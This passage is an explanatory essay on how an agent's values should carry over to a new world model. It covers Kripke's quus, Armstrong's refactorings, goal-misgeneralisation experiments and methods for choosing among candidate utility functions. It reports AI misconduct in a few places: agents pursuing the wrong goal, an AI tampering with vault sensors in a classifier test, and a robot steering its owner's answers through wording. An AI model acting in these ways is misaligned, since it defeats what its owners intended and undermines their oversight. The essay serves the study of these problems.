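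The philosopher Saul Kripke made a similar argument about rules in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses it. In the example, a woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic says that by "plus" she always meant *quus*, which gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The sceptic concludes that she should answer 5 if she wants to use the word as she did before.

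All her past sums fit both addition and quus. She might say that she was following a general instruction, such as counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can interpret "counting" in an equally odd way. She might also say that she has always been disposed to give the sum. But some numbers are too large for her to have any disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers.

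An engineer could write a translation that works like quus. It would keep the robot's old utilities wherever the old model applied, and everywhere else it would assign higher utility the farther the coins are from the jar. This translation passes both the ordering test and the lottery test.

Kripke's sceptic concludes that nobody means anything by any word, which Kripke himself called "insane and intolerable". The tester can accept the much weaker conclusion that a list of old rankings does not determine how to continue it. The robot's case is harder than the woman's in one way. Most people believe that she did mean addition, even if they can't say what makes that true. But the robot's formula had no input for a crack, so there may be no fact about how much it really valued a coin there.

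Goodman's solution was to favour words that people have often used in past predictions, so he preferred "green" to "grue". This works less well after a change of world model, when many of the words may be new.

### Red cubes and blue eggs

Even if a tester banned translations with odd conditions like those in "grue" and "quus", the remaining ordinary translations could still disagree. A formal model that Armstrong published in 2020 shows this. He describes a world model by its *features*, its *environments* and its probabilities. Features are pieces of information such as the pressure or temperature of a gas. Environments are the combinations of features for which the model is meant to work. The probabilities measure how likely some features are, given others.

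A *refinement* is a new model that covers all the old environments and is better in some way, such as being more accurate. For example, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike, and van der Waals's equation refines it by adding a feature for how much room the molecules take up. Ignoring that feature gives back a description in the old model. This gives a map φ from some of the new environments onto all the old ones.

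Armstrong calls a new reward function R\* a *refactoring* of the old one, R, if

*R*\*(*e*) = *R*(φ(*e*)) for every new environment *e* that φ maps to an old one.

In those environments, R\* is the pullback of R, so a refactoring passes the lottery test as well as the ordering test. In all other environments, R\* can take any value.

Armstrong's main example, which he adapted from Yudkowsky, has two kinds of object. Some are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night, and the others are furry blue eggs that glow. The old model records only colour and texture, and the old reward is the number of red objects. The new model also records shape and glow. In the old environments, the red objects, the smooth objects, the cubes and the dark objects are all the same things. Any reward of the form

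α(red objects) + β(smooth objects) + γ(cubes) + δ(dark objects), with α + β + γ + δ = 1,

is therefore a refactoring. If a room contains three red cubes and five blue eggs, each of the four counts is 3, so every such mix gives a reward of 3.

The coefficients can even be negative. Here is what four of these rewards give for a single object, including two objects that never appeared in the old environments:

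| Reward | Smooth red cube, dark | Furry blue egg, glowing | Furry red cube, dark | Smooth blue cube, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red objects | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth objects | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal mix of all four | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cubes + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

All four rewards agree about the familiar objects. But an agent with the last reward could double its reward by painting its red cubes blue, even though the original reward was for red objects. The ordering test allows still more rewards, because under it the coefficients can add up to any positive number.

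The disagreement would remain even with a huge number of familiar objects. Armstrong imagines adding one furry red cube to a billion ordinary red cubes and a trillion blue eggs. Counting red objects and counting smooth objects then no longer give the same total. Even if the extra object is an ordinary red cube, a reward could count every red object except that one. Armstrong responds by considering only "natural" refactorings, which requires some way to decide what is natural.

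An agent may also fail to notice that it has a choice. Suppose it first sees only colour and learns to count red objects. It then moves to a wider world that contains blue cubes and red eggs, but still notices only their colour, so it keeps counting red objects. When it later begins to notice shape, continuing to count red objects seems obvious. But if it had gone straight from its first examples to a model with both colour and shape, it would have seen that counting cubes fits those examples just as well. Armstrong therefore recommends checking each new model against the original examples rather than the most recent translation. A tester can do this by keeping a record of those examples.

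### Features that always occurred together

Armstrong's example is a case of a more general problem with correlated features. Suppose a translation gives each feature of an object in the jar a weight and adds the weights up. In all the robot's old cases, the objects in the jar were coins, which are both metal discs and money. Let *w*₁ be the weight for being a metal disc and *w*₂ the weight for being money. A coin was worth 10, so

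*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 10.

The old cases don't determine the two weights any further. The new model also includes washers, which are metal discs but not money, and banknotes, which are money but not metal discs. A washer is worth *w*₁, which could be any number, and a banknote is worth 10 − *w*₁. One translation could keep a coin's old value while valuing a washer at 10 and a banknote at 0, so the robot would willingly fill the jar with washers. Another could keep the coin's old value while valuing a washer at −5 and a banknote at 15.

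The two new values always add up to 10, so choosing one determines the other. In general, if a translation has *k* weights and the features varied in only *r* independent ways in the old cases, *k* − *r* of the weights remain free. The red cubes and blue eggs have four weights, but their features all vary together, so three weights are free.

### When old cases do limit new ones

One well-chosen old case can determine *w*₁ and *w*₂. If the old model also included a washer in the jar and valued it at 0, then *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 10. The tester can then work out that a banknote is worth 10, although the old model had no banknotes. If she knows only that the robot ranked a coin above a washer, she can tell that *w*₂ is positive and so a banknote is worth something, but she can't tell how much.

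This calculation assumes that the values of the features add up, which they often don't. Someone may want a pair of shoes but have no use for a left shoe or a right shoe alone. No weights for the two shoes fit all of these preferences, because each shoe would have a weight of 0, which would make the pair worth 0 too.

*Dominance* requires a weaker assumption. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect the agent cares about and better in at least one. De Blanc's corridor is a simple example where the only respect is distance to the right. Suppose the agent valued the four old cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, and the tester matched them with new cells 1, 2, 4 and 5. New cell 3 could then take any of nine positions in the ranking, including ties. If the agent always prefers to be further right, cell 3 must rank between cells 2 and 4. Its utility must then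 be between 1 and 2, but the tester still doesn't know where in that range.

The assumption has to be true of the agent. For example, an agent that wanted to stand near a power socket in the second cell would not always prefer to be further right. Dominance also doesn't rank two options when one is better in one respect and worse in another, such as when one has more coins but a hurt cat.

In 1982 the economist Hal Varian showed how to use a shopper's past choices to set limits of this kind on how she would rank a basket of goods she had never bought. Suppose she bought four apples and four pears when each fruit cost £1. She could have bought five apples and two pears for £7, so she presumably likes that basket less than the one she chose. If she always prefers more fruit, she also likes it more than two apples and two pears, so the new basket must rank between those two baskets.

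A basket of seven apples and three pears would have cost £10, which is more than she spent. It has more apples than the basket she bought but fewer pears, so the economist can't tell from her purchase or from dominance which she prefers. More purchases at different prices could narrow this down. But they would reveal nothing about a fruit she had never come across, unless the economist could describe it by qualities she already valued, such as sweetness.

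Even with much more data, several goals can usually explain the same behaviour, as with the Panama doctors and their bowls. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) expects this ambiguity to be irreducible.

### Agents that agree in training and diverge later

Experiments with AI agents show how this ambiguity affects behaviour. Researchers reward an agent for reaching a goal in one set of situations and then put it in new ones. If another goal would have earned the same rewards in training, the agent may have learned that goal instead. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent remains skilful in the new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

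These agents do not go through a full ontological crisis. A commenter on Armstrong's model described a program trained to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs. It may mislabel a white cat, but its set of possible pictures and labels has not changed. Armstrong replied that lessons from one problem may apply to the other. They do apply when we ask how much remains undecided after agreement on old cases, because the training situations serve as the old cases.

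The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right, avoiding enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

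At least three goals fit the training levels: getting the coin, moving right, and touching the wall at the end. Two parts of the same agent learned different goals. The part that estimates how well things are going gave the highest value to being next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right every time it got there, in 114 trials.

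In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in its way. Its training gave it no reason to care more about colour than shape.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents became much better at finding it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the original experiment in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to collect the coin by continuing to learn on levels where the coin had been moved, without any information about rewards there. The original rewards fitted both goals, so something in the design of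 the learning method must have favoured the coin.

More recently, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how much variation an agent needs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* begins with a theorem about good but imperfect training. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training can stop at any agent whose average score is within 0.02 of the best possible. An agent with the wrong goal loses nothing on levels where the right and wrong goals lead to the same behaviour, and at most 1 point on each of the others. If those other levels make up no more than 2% of the training, the agent loses at most 0.02 on average, so training can stop with an agent that has the wrong goal.

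They tested this with a mouse that had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner usually worked too. With ordinary training, the mouse kept pursuing the wrong goal until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only 1% when the cheese was usually on a dish. The researchers also tried training methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and 1% was enough for all of them in the corner maze.

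The theorem also gives a tester reason to be wary of accepting a translation that fails a few comparisons. If only 2% of her pairs distinguish money from metal discs such as washers, a translation that values washers instead of money could still get 98% right. She would do better to look for pairs on which plausible translations disagree than to add more pairs on which they all agree.

Language models can misgeneralise in the same way. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model that at first answered as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" otherwise. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused to answer those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A only. Its accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%,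 but its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

Alice's rule resembles quus, but it depends on a label instead of the size of the numbers. A rule of answering every question would have earned the same rewards, because no rewarded question had the other label. The researchers chose Alice's rule, so the experiment shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often it happens by accident. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term *goal-environment ambiguity* for training in which two goals lead to the same behaviour but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. It includes a general proof that such training may result in goal misgeneralisation.

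In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that agents usually don't behave erratically where their training gave them no guidance. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again with another object. Next, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which object it reached first. The training had never rewarded the agents for ranking these objects.

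The agents nevertheless had fairly consistent rankings. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the other pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in the maze with the yellow gem. The agents also often kept some liking for features of their first object after training on the second, and if the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change an agent's preferences considerably.

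Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from an agent's training history, so they were not random. But the preferences depended on how the agent learned as well as on what its training had rewarded. So a translation's consistent ranking of all the new cases is no evidence that the old cases support that ranking.

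## Choosing among the utility functions that pass

Since the old ordering can't rank the translations that pass, an engineer needs another way to choose one. She could pick the simplest, ask the robot's owner, or make the robot act cautiously while several translations remain possible.

### Preferring simple translations

Because there are a huge number of refactorings, Armstrong accepted only *natural* ones. Roughly, a natural refactoring is simple to define using the new model's features and closely matches the old rewards in the old environments. He did not define "simple" or "closely" precisely, so a refactoring can be more or less natural.

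This rule removes the quus-like translation, because its definition needs an extra clause to reverse the robot's values wherever the old model did not apply. It also removes a reward that counts every red object except one. But sometimes the correct utility function does include an exception. Suppose a factory robot sorts red cubes from blue eggs, and the manager keeps one of each in a display case for visitors. A robot with the simplest utility function would sort the display pieces too.

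Which translation is simplest also depends on the features the new model lists. Armstrong points out that it matters whether a new feature is temperature or distance from a standard temperature. Suppose an agent's old cases were rooms between 10 and 20 degrees, and it preferred the warmer ones. If the new model lists temperature, the shortest translation is "the hotter, the better". If it lists distance from 20 degrees, the shortest is "the closer to 20, the better". Both pass the ordering test, but only the first ranks a room at 40 degrees above one at 20.

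The simplest translation can be wrong even in a sensible language. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Armstrong imagines an AI that learns its goal from videos of happy people. The goal "make videos like these" fits the examples perfectly, and he expects it to be simpler than "make people happy" or to fit better. He thinks "make people happy" would still be fairly easy to find, and far easier to fit to the videos than a goal about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. But he does not want to rely much on simplicity to choose between making people happy and making videos.

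Simplicity is therefore most useful for rejecting absurd translations. It doesn't help the engineer decide whether the robot should value coins as metal discs or as money, because both descriptions are short.

### Finding the cases where translations disagree

The owner could tell her, but she has to ask him about cases where her translations disagree, such as a washer.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) developed a way to find such cases for image classifiers in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their example, every cow in the labelled pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. They train a network with two outputs that must both label these pictures correctly. Training also pushes the two outputs to be statistically independent on new, unlabelled pictures, so one may learn to recognise animals and the other backgrounds.

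The method then measures how much the outputs differ on each new picture. A person labels the pictures on which they differ most, such as a cow in a desert, and the method keeps whichever output gets more of them right. In tests where the labelled pictures could not separate the two clues, this method did better with four new labels than two other methods did with 128.

The engineer could likewise score new cases by how much her translations disagree about them. She needs at least two translations, because one translation's uncertainty doesn't reliably show where it is wrong. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a misleading clue can be highly confident about exactly the cases it gets wrong. For example, a robot that has learned to value metal discs will assign value to washers with high confidence.

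She doesn't need to consider every possible translation. Armstrong gives the example of pictures that show either a 0 above another 0 or a 1 above another 1. People notice two clues, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could use any curve in either digit. If the new pictures show a 0 above a 1, the program needs to separate the top digit from the bottom one. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it needs to separate the halves. Similarly, the robot needs to distinguish money from metal discs only if it may come across things like washers and banknotes.

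### How well rival candidates work in practice

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues tested a related method, ACE, in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). It trains two classifiers to disagree confidently, but only on the new pictures where they already disagree most. The user has to assume a minimum share of new pictures on which the two should disagree.

One test used photographs of waterbirds, mostly on water, and land birds, mostly on land. The worst group is the combination of bird and background on which a classifier is least accurate.

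| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 91.0% | 67.7% |
| ACE, assuming at least 10% disagreement | 88.9% | 53.9% |
| ACE, assuming at least 50% disagreement | 92.8% | 70.9% |

ACE did much better than ordinary training with the higher assumption, but hardly any better in the worst group with the lower one. The researchers also used the test answers to decide which classifier had learned about birds, so the results show that the method produced a good candidate, but not that a user could have identified it without those answers.

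In another test, the classifiers had to tell whether a diamond was in a vault or an AI had tampered with the sensors to make it look that way. ACE scored within one percentage point of the best method, although it used no measurements from the cases where tampering was possible. The researchers knew that tampering happened only when the diamond was gone, which the labelled cases alone would not have told them. They could therefore design the method so that the classifier they wanted answered "no" whenever the two classifiers disagreed.

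Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that the performance of earlier methods of this kind depended heavily on the new data and the type of network. They tested Lee and colleagues' method and one from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which trains a second model to fit the old data but disagree with the first as much as possible on new data. Lee and colleagues' method worked best when the two clues conflicted in half the new pictures, and the *Agree to Disagree* method worked best when they always conflicted. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points with other mixtures. Using the second-best type of network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and increasing the number of candidates from two to five brought no meaningful improvement.

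Benoit and colleagues also proved that a varied list of candidates may not contain a good one. For example, with four new yes-or-no cases, seven candidates can each disagree with every other on at least two cases, yet none gets more than two right. Asking the owner can't fix this, because his answers only help the engineer choose among the candidates she already has. Armstrong considers it harder to get the right candidate onto the list than to choose it from there.

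### When the owner has no answer

The owner can probably say at once whether he wants washers in his jar. But he may have no view, even after thinking about it, on whether an ancient coin that no shop accepts counts as spare change.

His answer may also depend on how the question is worded. Suppose he would say yes to "Should I keep collecting metal discs?" and no to "Should I fill your jar with scrap?" A robot that can predict both answers can choose its own values by choosing the wording. The engineer could train it on examples of honest and manipulative questions, but two honest questions might still get different answers. As the robot gets better at predicting people, it could also learn to influence which questions they label honest. Armstrong describes asking people as a practical stopgap for current systems.

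### Acting cautiously

If the owner is away, the robot could choose something that is acceptable under all the remaining translations. Suppose there are three, and they all value each coin in the jar at 10. The first values only metal discs, the second values only money, and the third gives 5 points for each property. The robot can put one of these collections in the jar:

| Collection | Metal | Money | Both | Lowest | Average | Product |
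|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8,000 |
| One coin and five washers | 60 | 10 | 35 | 10 | 35 | 21,000 |
| Nine washers | 90 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the worst case chooses the two coins. One that maximises the average chooses nine washers, which are worthless if the owner wanted money. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the values, which ranks the options in the same order as multiplying the values when they are all positive. This favours the coin with five washers, because it has some value under every translation and a very high value under two of them.

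These choices depend on the scales of the functions. The engineer can multiply every value in the money column by ten, and the function will still pass the ordering test. The lowest values then become 20, 35 and 0, so the worst-case rule switches to the coin with five washers. She can prevent this by making every function keep the old numbers for the old cases. But the product also depends on the zero point. If she adds 100 to every value in the three columns, the nine washers have the highest product, although each function ranks the collections as before.

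The worst-case rule also fails if she includes every function that passes. One passing function gives washers a value of minus a million, and another does the same for banknotes, so the robot would refuse anything new, however harmless. If all its options included something new, there would be no limit to how bad each one could be, and the rule could not rank them. She has to shorten the list of functions before she can use the rule.

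Mixing translations has a similar problem if some are opposites. Filan gives the example of someone who wants a high bank balance. One extension of this value never changes. Another reverses when the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that keeps growing, reaches a length it has never had before. After that, the two extensions are opposites, so their average is zero.

Armstrong replies that an extension that doubles the value at that point is just as valid as one that reverses it, so the odd extensions tend to cancel out. If the ordinary, reversed and doubled extensions have equal weight, their average is two-thirds of the ordinary value, so the person would still want a high balance. When Filan asks what makes the odd extensions equally valid, Armstrong appeals partly to simplicity and partly to evidence about people. Human values don't usually reverse for no reason, and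 most people would say they don't want theirs to.

Mixing is easier when the agent can satisfy several values at once. For example, an agent unsure whether to promote human happiness or make paperclips can do some of each, but it has no such compromise if it is unsure whether suffering is good or bad.

The robot could also measure how much it loses by mixing, and ask for help when the loss is large. If it knew which function was right, it could get 90, 20 or 45 from its best collection, an average of about 51.7. The best it can do with an equal mix is 45, so the loss is about 6.7. That average loss is small, even though the nine washers would leave an owner who wanted money with nothing.

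### Keeping features that all old cases shared

The old cases may also share features that nobody thought to mention. Suppose an AI learns to make people happy from examples of happy and sad people. Everyone in the examples is human, so a reward that ignores whether someone is human fits every example, and the AI might replace people with smiling robots.

Armstrong suggests penalising situations that would have been unlikely under the old model. A simple version values a situation *e* at

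*R*(*e*) + α log *Q*(*e*),

where R is the original reward, Q is the old model's probability for the situation, and α is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 1 and the logarithm is to base 10. Finding a coin in the usual way is worth 10 and has a probability of 1/100, so its value falls to 8. Tearing up the floor to get two coins is worth 20, but if the old model gave it a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, its value falls to 5. The robot leaves the floor alone.

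The penalty also applies to harmless changes. If the model records dates and all the old cases happened before today, every future situation has a probability of zero and an infinite penalty. The engineer could exempt the date, or add labelled examples of robots so that the reward itself distinguishes them from people. A medical AI trained on healthy patients could let digestion and brain activity vary separately to concentrate on the brain. Each of these changes requires judging which features matter.

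The penalty can make a translation fail the ordering test. If a coin in the jar is worth 10 but has a probability of one in a hundred million, its value falls to 2. A coin under the sofa, worth 4 with a probability of 1/10, falls only to 3 and now ranks above the coin in the jar. The engineer could avoid this by penalising only new cases, or by having the robot stop and ask when it encounters unfamiliar features.

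### Could a method extend concepts safely by itself?

According to one argument, it is probably impossible for an automatic method to learn a concept from a limited set of labelled cases and safely extend it to new ones.

Suppose the question is whether a diamond is in a vault, and people can answer it perfectly in some easy cases. The method uses those answers to produce a rule for harder cases. The rule must be safe, meaning it never returns "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may return "no" when the true answer is "yes". It must also be helpful, meaning it returns "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

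The engineer could use such a method repeatedly. Every new "yes" is correct, so she can add it to the labelled cases and run the method again. If she combines two safe rules into one that returns "yes" whenever either does, the combined rule is also safe. If the method always finds another true "yes" case while any remain, it can stop only when it has found them all. The combined rule then returns the correct answer for every case, including those that nobody understood at the start.

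This does not prove that the process would ever finish. It also assumes she can keep training models whose internal calculations contain what the next rule needs. But if such a method did work, it would seem to contain information about people's values that nobody had put there.

For example, suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog starves because the molecules in food on Earth now have the wrong handedness for its body to use. A safe rule should not call this dog healthy. But nobody would mind if the diamond became its mirror image, and moving or rotating the dog would be harmless. To treat these changes correctly, the method would need to know what people value about dogs and diamonds, but it has seen only answers to factual questions about ordinary cases. If it refused to judge strange cases, it would need similar knowledge to decide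 which ones were too strange.

Critics disagree about whether such a method has a true boundary to find. One replies that if we assume every case has a correct answer, we have already assumed the information that seems to come from nowhere. The method may not need a complete boundary, because it could answer "ambiguous" about a diamond that someone took apart and reassembled molecule by molecule. An agent could then choose plans that clearly keep the diamond safe.

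Another critic points out that the argument first excludes ambiguous cases and later seems to include them. If it does, there was never much reason to expect the method to keep succeeding. A third critic suggests that the method could stop at a limited set of cases that follow from the labelled ones on fairly weak assumptions.

A defender of the argument replies that no safety guarantee is possible without a true boundary, because no fact would determine which answers were wrong. That is a good reason not to promise correct answers to ambiguous cases, but the method can leave those cases unanswered. The dog is a bigger problem for the critics because it would not look ambiguous to someone who had never heard of molecular handedness. The method would have to detect a danger that the people who labelled its cases could not see.

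### Which commitments are easiest to defend

Asking the owner assumes that his answers should determine what the robot values. This is the easiest assumption to defend for a machine he bought to serve him, provided he has a definite view and answers different fair questions consistently. The engineer still has to find a good set of candidates, but she can add more if he rejects them all.

She can also defend a limited preference for simplicity. Rejecting translations that suddenly reverse a value for no reason fits what most people say about how they want their values to develop. That doesn't justify choosing metal over money merely because the definition of metal is a few words shorter.

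Caution adds an attitude to risk that the robot's old utility function may not contain. It is easiest to justify when a mistake would be permanent and waiting would do little harm. For example, the robot can leave a pile of washers on the floor until its owner gets home. If waiting could also do serious harm, the engineer has to decide which harm matters more rather than rely on calling one option cautious.

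A permanent penalty for unfamiliar features is the hardest option to defend, because it makes the robot value familiarity for its own sake. Using unfamiliar features only as a signal to ask for help requires a much weaker assumption, that a new kind of situation may involve something the owner cares about.

Someone translating her own values can look for cases where the candidate utility functions rank outcomes differently and ask herself which ranking she agrees with. If she has no view even after careful thought, she can still choose one, but she would be adding to her values rather than discovering what they already were.
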